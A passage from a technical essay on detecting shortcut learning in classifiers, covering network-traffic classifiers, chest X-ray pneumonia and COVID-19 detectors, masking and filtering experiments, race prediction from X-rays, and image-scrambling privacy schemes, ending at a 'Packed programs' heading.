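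The method also doesn't identify the shortcut for an auditor. The directions are internal to the model, so somebody would still have to work out whether they correspond to water, a sequence number or something else. The method learns best from held-out samples on which the shortcut fails, and there will be few of these if packets from the same connections appear in both the training and held-out data.

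### Confirming an attribution

An attribution gives reason to suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, and occlusion can then test this. If a heatmap highlights the window size, the evaluator can swap window sizes between chat and video packets and check whether the model's classifications switch too. For comparison, the evaluator can change an equally large field with a low attribution. If swapping window sizes doesn't change the classifications, the evaluator should rule out that other fields give the model the same information before rejecting the hypothesis.

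A classifier may still rely on a field with low attribution. In the example with two sufficient cues, the gradient was zero for both. If an evaluator already has a list of plausible shortcuts, such as a packet's identifier fields, it is safer to test them all directly and use attribution to look for others.

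## Testing in a different environment

A test in a different environment can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. The evaluator trains a classifier on data from one place, period, set of machines or network, and tests it on data collected under other conditions. A cue that comes from how the training data were collected should stop working on the new data, while genuine structure should carry over. A grouped split can separate only the sources within one dataset, so if one laboratory recorded everything with the same software, any quirk of that software will be present on both sides of every split.

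As with a stricter split, a lower score may mean only that the task has become harder. A stable score does not rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may work in both environments.

### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the model separates scans with pneumonia from scans without it.

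| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Pooling raised the score because most pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most healthy patients from the NIH, so a model could rank many pairs of patients correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone scored 0.861.

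The model's score fell from 0.931 on pooled data from its two training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, but it scored below 0.815 at each training hospital separately. The pooled score was therefore inflated, and the model may not have got worse at all in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, which leaves a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885). Studies that pool data from several environments should also report the score within each one.

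A second experiment gives much better evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
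| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, the model did about equally well on images from the training hospitals and from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The hospitals, the equipment and the amount of data stayed the same, so the gap between the two results must come from the link between hospital and disease. The decline in Indiana by itself is less certain, again because there were only 39 cases.

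Removing the cue from the images would have been difficult. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the network did not need the metal tokens visible on some scans.

Even a model built for one hospital can have this problem. Another network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test scans. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

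Newer models still encode the medical centre strongly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten large models that turn images of stained tissue into embeddings. A simple classifier using the embeddings from one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Another classifier copied the labels of the most similar images. When it chose the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the closest image of that wrong type came from the same centre as the misclassified image in over 95% of cases. If centres had no influence, this would happen about 20% of the time.

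Even if the hospital can be identified from the embeddings, this does not necessarily harm the medical classification. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) is a study of stomach tissue from several hospitals. Subtracting each hospital's average embedding reduced accuracy at identifying the hospital from 91.0% to 70.9%, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. A stronger correction reduced this accuracy to below 60% but did not improve the medical classification any further, so the remaining traces of the hospital seem to have been irrelevant to the task.

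### How ShortcutCatcher works

A drop in a new environment shows that something is wrong without showing which feature is responsible. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, automate the search. All four of them had also worked on *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*. Their method needs a large training dataset, a small labelled verification set from another scenario, and a check set that resembles the verification set. It then works as follows:

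1. Train a model on the training dataset and score it on the verification set.
2. Rank the features by their importance to the model.
3. Take the five most important features. Remove each in turn, retrain, and score the new model on the verification set.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose removal gave the highest verification score.
5. Repeat from the start with the remaining features, and remember the best model found so far.
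6. Score that model on the check set, which played no part in the search.

Recursive feature elimination, a standard feature selection method, removes the features that a model uses least, so that the model can still score well on similar data with fewer inputs. It would therefore remove a perfect shortcut last. ShortcutCatcher instead searches the features that the model uses most for those that hurt its performance in a different environment.

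The most important feature may be genuine, so importance alone is not a reason to remove it. When the researchers always removed the top feature without trying alternatives, one of their test scores did not improve. The extra retraining is manageable, since the whole search took about two and a half hours on a dataset with 86 features.

### What it found

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. VPN has six kinds of activity, such as chat and email. App-Time has traffic from 27 Android apps, some of it recorded a month after the rest. App-Ver has 25 apps in two versions each. TLS-120 is Lin and colleagues' collection of 120 websites. The models received only header fields, from single packets for TLS-120 and from the first five packets of each flow for the others.

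The verification and check sets always came from later traffic or from the other app version. In the hardest scenario, the researchers also imitated a move to another network by replacing the IP addresses, shifting the TCP timestamps by a random amount for each flow and recomputing the checksums. The table gives the macro-F1 of a random forest, in per cent, before and after features were removed.

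| Dataset | Test part of the training dataset | Later data, before | Later data, after | Later data with forged headers, before | Later data with forged headers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | 53.9 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| App-Time | 66.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| App-Ver | 70.5 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| TLS-120 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

On the forged data, scores rose by a factor of between 1.5 and 3.2. These ratios overstate the method's benefit because the starting scores were so low. If the six VPN activities are equally common, random guessing gives about 17%, so the forest's 11.4% was worse than guessing. TabICL, a newer model, improved more than fivefold on the same data, from 4.9% to 26.5%, but its starting score was close to the 4.8% or so that a model would get by giving the same answer for every flow. A small neural network did not improve,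 scoring 21.2% before and 21.1% after.

The low final scores may be more useful than the gains, because a developer who saw only App-Time's 66.5% would badly overestimate how well the model would do if addresses and clocks changed.

On VPN, ShortcutCatcher removed TCP timestamps and parts of the IP addresses early in the search. Timestamps were already a suspected shortcut. When the researchers split the training dataset at random instead of by time, the model scored 88.0% on the test set but only 11.0% on later, unforged traffic.

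TCP checksums were among the first features removed from the app data. A checksum normally depends on a packet's contents. The phones or computers that made these recordings left its calculation to the network hardware, so the capture software saved the packets before they had a correct checksum. According to Zhao and colleagues, all packets in a flow therefore carried the same wrong value, which worked as a flow identifier. Because the apps were recorded one after another, ranges of these identifiers could reveal the app.

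A simpler explanation may be that the model used the unfinished checksum to recognise servers, since such a checksum usually depends mostly on the two IP addresses. Either way, the dataset's creators had missed this artifact, although they had taken care to avoid shortcuts based on time.

### How far to trust the method

Part of the result is circular, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They forged the headers in the verification data, which made the addresses and timestamps useless for classification, and the method then reported that these fields did not work there. The checksums are only a partial exception, because the forging step also recomputed them. The researchers had not set out to test checksums, but this step exposed them as a shortcut.

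The forged addresses were also unlike those of a real network. They all came from one range, in which every address begins with 128.66. The model received each of an address's four numbers as a separate feature, so the first two were the same in every forged packet. On App-Time, these two parts of the destination address were the first features that ShortcutCatcher removed. Some of the drop before removal may come from this unusual input rather than from the loss of familiar servers. In a real move to another network, many popular services would also keep some of their addresses.

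The unforged data avoid both problems, and the gains there are much smaller, except on VPN. The score rose by 17.4 points on VPN, 4.2 on App-Time and 0.2 on App-Ver, and did not change on TLS-120. The VPN gain is the best evidence that the method can find shortcuts without help, although the check set had only 240 flows.

Like any method that removes one feature at a time, ShortcutCatcher has trouble with redundant shortcuts. Suppose an address and a checksum both identify the server, and a model that uses either one scores 20% on the verification set. A model that used only packet length, a genuine feature, would score 60%. Removing only the address or only the checksum leaves the score at 20%. Removing packet length may not change the score either, because the model was hardly using it. The scores then provide no good basis for choosing which feature to remove, and ShortcutCatcher may permanently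 remove packet length.

The published algorithm can sometimes avoid this problem, because it removes the best of the five candidates even when none of them raises the score. If it removes the address first, removing the checksum in the next round lifts the score to 60%. But a user who stops at the first round without a gain would miss both shortcuts. The problem is common in this kind of data, since five packets give five timestamps and five echoed timestamps that all contain nearly the same information. For future work, Zhao and colleagues suggest removing such groups together.

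The search can also overfit a small verification set. The VPN set had only 60 flows, so one flow changes the accuracy by 1.7 points, and the method compares hundreds of models on it. When the researchers repeated the search on App-Ver with five random verification sets of 100 flows, the final score averaged 31.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The separate check set keeps this overfitting from inflating the reported score, but it does not show that every removed feature was a shortcut. Because it had the same kind of forged headers as the verification set, it also cannot show how the model would do on a network that differs in some other way.

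Labelled data from the new scenario can also be used for training. A good comparison would add the verification flows to the training data and keep all the features. If that raised the check score just as much, removing features would still help explain the model, but it would not be the best way to improve it.

### When the network changes the traffic

A classifier can fail in a new environment even when it has not lost an identifier. In *Rosetta*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2023) resent the recorded payloads of encrypted flows over different networks. They trained six neural networks to tell harmless from malicious flows using only the sequence of packet lengths. All the training flows had travelled over a local network. The table gives the six models' average scores in per cent.

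| Network used for testing | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Within China, wired | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| Within China, Wi-Fi | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Within China, 4G | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Within China, 3G | 54.4 | 40.0 |
| Korea to China | 56.5 | 42.4 |
| United States to China | 57.2 | 37.9 |

The payloads were the same everywhere and the models' inputs contained no addresses, so the drop must come from how the networks carried the data. Xie and colleagues trace it to three effects. When a packet gets lost, TCP sends it again, which can move its length later in the sequence. TCP may also resend packets that had already arrived, so part of the sequence appears twice. On a slow connection, the sender may combine several small pieces of data into one packet. In one example, packets of 51, 163 and 380 bytes became a single packet of 514 bytes, which is their sum minus two 40-byte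 headers.

They confirmed this by changing one condition at a time. For one of the models, raising the delay from 0 to 50 milliseconds lowered accuracy from 99% to about 55%. Losing 10% of packets lowered it to 78%. Reducing the maximum packet size from 1,500 to 700 bytes lowered F1 from 99% to below 70%.

Rosetta, the method they propose, trains a network on simulated versions of these changes to give similar embeddings to different versions of one flow. It raised average F1 from 37.9% to 82.5% on the route from the United States and lowered it from 93.7% to 91.0% on the wired Chinese route. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present in the traffic after it crossed the network, but the original models had learned to use it only in the form it took on a local network.

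There is no evidence here that the models were recognising individual recordings, and packet lengths are a legitimate signal for traffic analysis. But a developer who claims that a model works on any network cannot count an exact sequence of lengths as genuine structure, because those exact lengths do not hold on other networks.

More recent work finds large drops between real networks too. Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *One Task to Rule Them All*, used traffic from two large networks to simulate a future in which some networks hide server names and others do not. They trained classifiers to recognise services on one network and tested them on the other. They also ruled out changes in the services over time as an explanation. Even with plenty of labelled data, the best classifiers scored between 30% and 40%, and a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training flow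 scored nearly as well.

Akbari and colleagues also retrained three published models, each on its own dataset and on the other two. The models did about equally well, except that each did unusually well on the dataset from its own paper. The developers had probably adjusted each model to suit its own dataset, which is a reason to test on data that was not used to design the model. A shortcut in the data would not explain the pattern, since all three models were trained on the same datasets.

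### Separating real change from a lost shortcut

A drop in score is easier to interpret if the evaluator also trains a model in the new environment. In Zech and colleagues' data, the model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. But a model trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 there, so the task was probably harder at the NIH, and training elsewhere lowered the score by about 0.033. When the NIH model was tested at Mount Sinai, its score fell by only 0.055, to 0.695, but this was 0.107 below the Mount Sinai model's score, a larger gap than the one at the NIH.

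This comparison is limited because the local model may use local shortcuts. It also cannot show why a model trained elsewhere does worse. Most of Mount Sinai's scans were of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's scans also counted pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A model could therefore lose accuracy between hospitals because the patients or the definition of pneumonia differ, even if it uses no shortcuts.

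A better design changes the suspected cue and the environment separately. To test addresses, an evaluator could replay the same flows over two networks, as Xie and colleagues did, and then score the model on each set of recordings with both familiar and unfamiliar addresses. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Familiar addresses | Unfamiliar addresses |
|---|---|---|
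| Original network | 95% | 60% |
| New network | 88% | 53% |

Here the new addresses lower the score by 35 points and the new network lowers it by 7, whichever changes first. An ordinary test in a new environment would show only the drop from 95% to 53%. If the size of each effect depended on which change came first, the evaluator could not assign each a fixed share of the drop, but would still learn that the model's use of addresses depends on the network.

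When the evaluator can choose the training data, Zech and colleagues' experiment with pneumonia rates is a good example to follow. For traffic, a laboratory could record chat and video on two networks and build two training sets of equal size. One would take most of its chat from the first network and most of its video from the second, and the other would take equal amounts of each from both. If the model trained on the unbalanced set does better than the other on similarly unbalanced test data but worse on a third network, the link between network and label is responsible. Any extra difficulty in classifying the third network's traffic may lower both models' scores, but it does not explain the difference between them because it is the same for both.

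### Shortcuts that both environments share

A classifier can pass a test in a new environment by using a shortcut that exists there too. On TLS-120, the random forest scored 61.4% on the test part of the training dataset and 59.4% on later traffic, and ShortcutCatcher found nothing to improve. After the researchers forged the headers, the same kind of model scored 9.5%. The websites had kept their addresses, so testing only on later traffic could not show how much the model depended on them. This dependence may not matter to an operator whose servers keep the same addresses or, as Wang and colleagues point out, in an industrial network with a fixed layout.

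A medical classifier can score well at many hospitals and still be of little use if it relies on a shortcut they share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a classifier may learn to detect tubes. Because hospitals everywhere use them, the classifier could do well at many hospitals. But it would miss emergency department patients who have not been treated yet, and those are the patients a doctor most needs help with.

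Testing at more hospitals of the same kind would not expose a shortcut that works at all of them. The evaluator needs cases where the label is the same but the cue is missing or different, such as X-rays taken before treatment, or a website that has moved to a new server. When nobody can collect such cases, a partial-input baseline can still give a warning. The evaluator trains this baseline on only the suspected cue in one environment and tests it in the other. If it does nearly as well as the full model in both, the full model's stable score is weak evidence that it has learned anything beyond the cue.

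Testing in one extra environment, however many samples it contains, doesn't show how a model will perform in all the others. Two hospitals or networks differ in many ways at once, and a model that happens to handle those differences may fail on the differences in a third. Results can also vary between training runs. Akbari and colleagues found that the best scores of different models on the new network varied less than the scores of one model trained in different ways. An evaluator should therefore use several environments where possible, train each model more than once, and report every score instead of only the average.

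## Masked images, scrambled images and packed programs

Cryptography implies that a classifier given properly encrypted data and no useful metadata will do no better than guessing. The same can't be assumed for a chest X-ray with the lungs blacked out, a photograph with its blocks shuffled, or a compressed program, because some content survives in each, and it may be legitimate for a classifier to use it. The evaluator therefore has to measure how well the surviving content predicts the label, then decide whether the classifier was supposed to rely on it.

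### Chest X-rays without lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Most took their positive scans from one public collection, assembled by Joseph Cohen and colleagues, and their negative scans from elsewhere. One team reported 98% accuracy on 50 scans from Cohen's collection and 50 healthy ones from the website Kaggle. The Kaggle scans were all of children, so a network could have done well just by recognising children.

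Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how much such differences reveal. They shrank each scan until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the middle with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify which of four collections a scan came from. The AUCs for telling Cohen's collection from each of the other three were 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993.

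Maguolo and Nanni did not train this network to diagnose, but when all the COVID-19 scans come from one collection and all the others from elsewhere, identifying a scan's collection also gives its diagnosis. Their experiment is a partial-input baseline, so it shows that a shortcut was available to the published classifiers, not that they used it.

The black square itself could have helped the network. AlexNet takes square inputs, so a scan of 360 by 450 pixels has to be squashed, which turns the black square into a rectangle about 189 pixels wide and 151 high. The network could then infer the original scan's proportions from the rectangle's, and those proportions may differ between collections. Maguolo and Nanni recognised that proportions could be a cue and repeated the test with scans cropped to nearly the same shape, a smaller black square and evened-out contrast. The AUCs for Cohen's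 collection were still between 0.921 and 0.974.

They also tried a stricter test, again with the lungs hidden. They trained a network to separate Cohen's scans from two of the three other collections, then tested it on unseen scans from Cohen's collection and the third. A fair test should give an AUC of 0.5, because there is almost nothing to diagnose from. The AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 when two of the collections were each left out of training, but 0.36 when the Kaggle collection was left out. The network had apparently learned to classify anything unlike its negative training scans as COVID-19, and the Kaggle scans, which were of children, differed from those negatives even more than the real COVID-19 scans did. An AUC well below 0.5 is therefore also a sign of a shortcut.

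### Auditing the COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined trained classifiers directly. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their audit in 2021. They rebuilt typical models from the literature using two datasets:

| | COVID-19 scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from Cohen's collection | 112,120, from one American hospital |
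| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Models trained on Dataset I did well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, even though the positive and negative scans in Dataset II came from the same region. Simpler networks did not close the gap. DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether the two datasets defined the disease differently, since some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted only scans on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

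Heatmaps highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the positive and negative collections. To test whether the model relied on these markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative scan. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive scan and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the positive scan, and four did on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a scan also raised the odds sharply, because patients in the positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

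These edits are strong evidence that the model used the markers, but the reported numbers come from a single pair of scans and do not measure how often the markers determined the model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. They reason that half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and that some of the rest could come from cues both datasets share, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much these shared cues contributed.

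Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that a team audited hundreds of models and found that the choice of network mattered little compared with the data. The team recommends that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative scans.

Later work searched for such cues in the datasets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that are each designed to detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. These classifiers detected both in COVIDx, a popular early dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of the positive scans in Dataset II. A dataset can therefore pass a check for sharpness and contrast and still contain other shortcuts.

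### Masking with better controls

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran a fuller set of masking experiments on 93,203 scans from PadChest, the Valencia hospital's collection. They trained models on five versions of the scans: the whole scan, the lungs alone, everything but the lungs, and two more that used a rectangular box in place of the lungs' exact outline. They then tested each model on all five versions.

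When the models were trained and tested on the same kind of image, they scored between 0.85 and 0.93 at detecting fluid around the lungs. For pneumonia, even the model given only the area outside the box scored 0.74. A baseline that used the patient's sex, birth year and the direction of the beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid. The area outside the lungs therefore predicts more than these three facts do.

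Some of that information may be medically relevant. An enlarged heart is visible outside the lungs, and fluid can collect just beyond their outline. To check this, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to look at some of the scans with the lungs removed. He found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart. The models therefore probably didn't rely mostly on signs that radiologists know, although a network could detect real signs of illness that radiologists don't look for.

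Two of their other results are less convincing. Models trained on whole scans did better on scans without lungs than on precisely cut-out lungs, which Sourget and colleagues count as evidence of shortcuts. But the scans were masked only at test time, and cut-out lungs on a black background look very unlike a normal scan. The models' embeddings reflect this. Their similarity to the embedding of the whole scan averaged 0.90 when the lungs were missing and 0.76 when only the lungs remained.

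They also report that models trained without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on scans from another collection, as one would expect if shortcuts are specific to a dataset. However, those scans included the lungs, which were absent from the training images, so the low scores could also reflect this difference. Testing the models on scans from the other collection with the lungs removed would have separated the two explanations.

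### When the outline gives the answer

A mask hides the pixels under it but not its own shape. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart largely by its width. If somebody cuts the heart out of every scan along its exact outline, the hole is as wide as the heart was, and a network can make the diagnosis from the width of the hole.

Sourget and colleagues found a leak of this kind in a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to recognise glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of a hollow in its centre. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

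| Visible part of the picture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangular box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

The table suggests that the model relies on the disc, as it should, except that it did better with the disc's exact outline than with a box that also contained the whole disc. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks for the glaucoma pictures only. The AUC of the model trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The AUC of the model trained with the disc removed also rose as the hole grew, up to a point, so both models evidently responded to the size of the mask.

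Enlarging a cut-out also adds a thin ring of retina around the disc, which could explain part of the first effect but not the second, since enlarging a hole adds no new tissue. The same experts diagnosed the pictures and drew the outlines, so an expert who suspected glaucoma might have drawn the disc slightly differently.

An evaluator can check for this leak by training a classifier on the silhouettes alone, with the mask in white and everything else in black. This is the image version of filling an encrypted payload with a constant. If the silhouettes predict the label, the evaluator can use the same mask on every picture, large enough to cover all the individual masks, and train again.

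Another advantage of boxes over precise masks is that they add no artificial edges inside the picture. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect diseases in 34,400 chest X-rays and tested them on another collection. The average AUC on the second collection was 0.742 for whole scans, 0.738 for scans cropped to a box around the lungs, and 0.696 for scans with everything blacked out except the lungs and a margin around them. The mask probably removed useful information or introduced misleading edges, since the score should have held steady or risen if the mask had mainly removed shortcuts specific to the first collection.

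*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared original scans with tightly and loosely masked ones. A network trained on the originals had the best average AUC, 79.4%. It may have used medical signs near the lungs, shortcuts, or both, and a test on scans from the same collection can't show which.

### Race prediction from filtered X-rays

Filtering removes one component of the whole picture rather than one region. A low-pass filter keeps the gradual changes in brightness across the picture, which leaves a blurred image, and a high-pass filter keeps the sharp changes from pixel to pixel, which leaves edges and grain.

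Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The main network had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on.

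The networks still did well when Gichoya and colleagues trained them on degraded images. Performance stayed high even with a high-pass filter so strong that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. A low-pass filter caused a large drop in performance only when the blur was severe. AUCs were above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels and better than chance even for images of 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, networks given one ninth of the image did almost as well as networks given all of it.

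The information is therefore highly redundant, so filtering does not show whether a network trained on whole images uses coarse or fine detail. A high score on a filtered image also does not show where the information comes from. Fine detail, for example, includes both bone texture and noise, which depends on the X-ray dose and the detector.

### Anatomy or machine settings

Two explanations have dominated the discussion. The networks may detect physical differences that are more common in some groups than in others. Or they may detect how the images were made, for example whether staff used a portable machine at the bedside, which may differ between groups for social or medical reasons. Race is a social category, as Gichoya and colleagues stress, so even a physical difference need not be genetic and could reflect living conditions or illness.

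Gichoya and colleagues tested some obvious physical explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. When they clipped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, a network's AUC was still about 0.95. These results rule out the measured characteristics as the main cue but provide little evidence about subtler anatomy. Disease may also matter more than the baselines indicate. A network trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUC of 0.75, though a smaller training set could also explain the lower AUC.

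They also report that the networks still performed well on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital. That is evidence against a purely technical cue, but it doesn't rule one out, because operators can choose different settings for different patients on the same machine. Good results at other hospitals don't rule one out either, because hospitals in one country may share habits.

Later evidence has strengthened the case that technical cues contribute to race prediction. In 2024, William Lotter found that acquisition and processing settings influenced race predictions on two of the same collections. Adjusting for these differences, without using the patients' race, also reduced a known tendency of disease classifiers to miss illness in some groups. Sutariya and Petersen cite him as finding that the position used for the scan contributes strongly to race prediction. *Confounders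 mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well at other institutions. Their race predictions were poor and apparently relied on other patient characteristics.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a tool that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words. Applied to scans from different racial groups, it mostly found differences in procedure and context, not anatomy. The paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. That is too strong, because the tool can find only differences that somebody can describe, and Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race well from images in which people could recognise nothing.

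The best evidence would come from comparing scans of the same patient taken with different settings. Many patients have had both a portable and a fixed scan within a few days, and an evaluator could check whether the predicted race changes between the two. A second test would train a classifier on the machine settings alone. If it reached an AUC of 0.6, those settings could not account for a network's 0.98. A third test would measure the network's AUC only among patients scanned with the same settings, to see how far it falls below 0.98. So far, it seems clear that settings contribute, but not that they explain the whole result.

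### From predicting race to using it

Gichoya and colleagues warn that medical networks appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different patient outcomes. They did not show this in their experiments, because they trained networks to predict race and did not test whether disease classifiers rely on it. Sutariya and Petersen review work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so training on disease had added little information about race.

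Sutariya and Petersen's own results suggest the same thing. They froze their disease networks and trained a small classifier on top to predict race. It had an AUC of 0.639 on scans from the training collection, far below the AUC of about 0.97 that Gichoya and colleagues reached by training directly to predict race. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different racial groups.

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping images to the lungs to reduce the encoding of race. Cropping lowered the race AUC on the second collection from 0.623 to 0.593, but the AUC on the first collection was essentially unchanged at 0.641. Cropping may therefore have left the information in place and only made the small race classifier transfer less well.

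### Scrambled and mixed images

Some researchers scramble images to protect privacy, so that a company can train a network on pictures its staff cannot recognise. The usual method divides each picture into square blocks, then shuffles the blocks, the pixels inside each block, or both. The information left in a picture depends on which parts are shuffled and on whether every picture is shuffled the same way.

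| Scrambling method | What survives |
|---|---|
| All pixels shuffled, in a new order for each picture | How often each brightness or colour occurs |
| Blocks shuffled, in a new order for each picture | Everything inside each block, such as texture and small objects |
| Pixels shuffled inside each block, in a new order each time | The colours of each block and the coarse layout |
| Any of these, in the same order for every picture | All the original information, with every pixel in a new but fixed place |

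Even the counts in the first row can be informative. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) used 298,827 scans to test whether race could be predicted from how often each shade of grey occurs, and according to Sutariya and Petersen, it can. Shuffling the pixels within each scan would not have changed the result, because it leaves these counts the same.

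The blocks in the second row contain much more. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that processes small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the evidence, ignoring their positions. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. A high score on shuffled blocks is therefore not suspicious in itself. The network could be recognising a cow by a patch of its hide, which is genuine structure, rather than by a patch of grass, which would be a shortcut.

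When every picture gets the same rearrangement, some networks lose nothing at all. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch, p, by a table of weights, W. If the scrambling applies the same rearrangement P to the pixels inside every patch, the network can learn the weights WP⁻¹ instead, and

WP⁻¹ × Pp = Wp.

If the scrambled blocks match the network's patches, the output is the same as for the original patch. The network can also handle shuffled blocks by learning new position codes. A convolutional network has more difficulty with scrambled images because it is designed for images in which neighbouring pixels belong together.

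An evaluator can test which information matters by scrambling every picture in a new random order and retraining the network. If the score stays high, the network needs only information that survives any reordering, such as colours or the contents of blocks. Training a simple classifier on colour counts then shows how much of the score colour can explain. If the score falls, the arrangement of the pixels mattered, which suggests that the original network had learned to undo the scrambling.

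Image mixing hides a picture by blending it with others. In InstaHide, a scheme that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, the encoded picture is

σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ),

where x₁ to xₖ are different pictures, the λs are random shares that add up to 1, and σ flips the sign of each pixel at random. The network trains on correspondingly mixed labels. The flips leave the size of each value intact, and each private picture appears in several mixtures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used these weaknesses to recover recognisable versions of the originals. Researchers have also reassembled shuffled blocks with methods for solving jigsaw puzzles.

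Such schemes have proved much weaker than encryption, and some of this weakness is unavoidable. If a network can tell two equally common classes of scrambled picture apart with 90% accuracy, it has an advantage of 0.8 in the security game, whereas a secure cipher keeps the advantage close to zero. A scheme that lets others train a useful classifier must therefore reveal something about the label, and can at best hide everything else.

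### Packed programs

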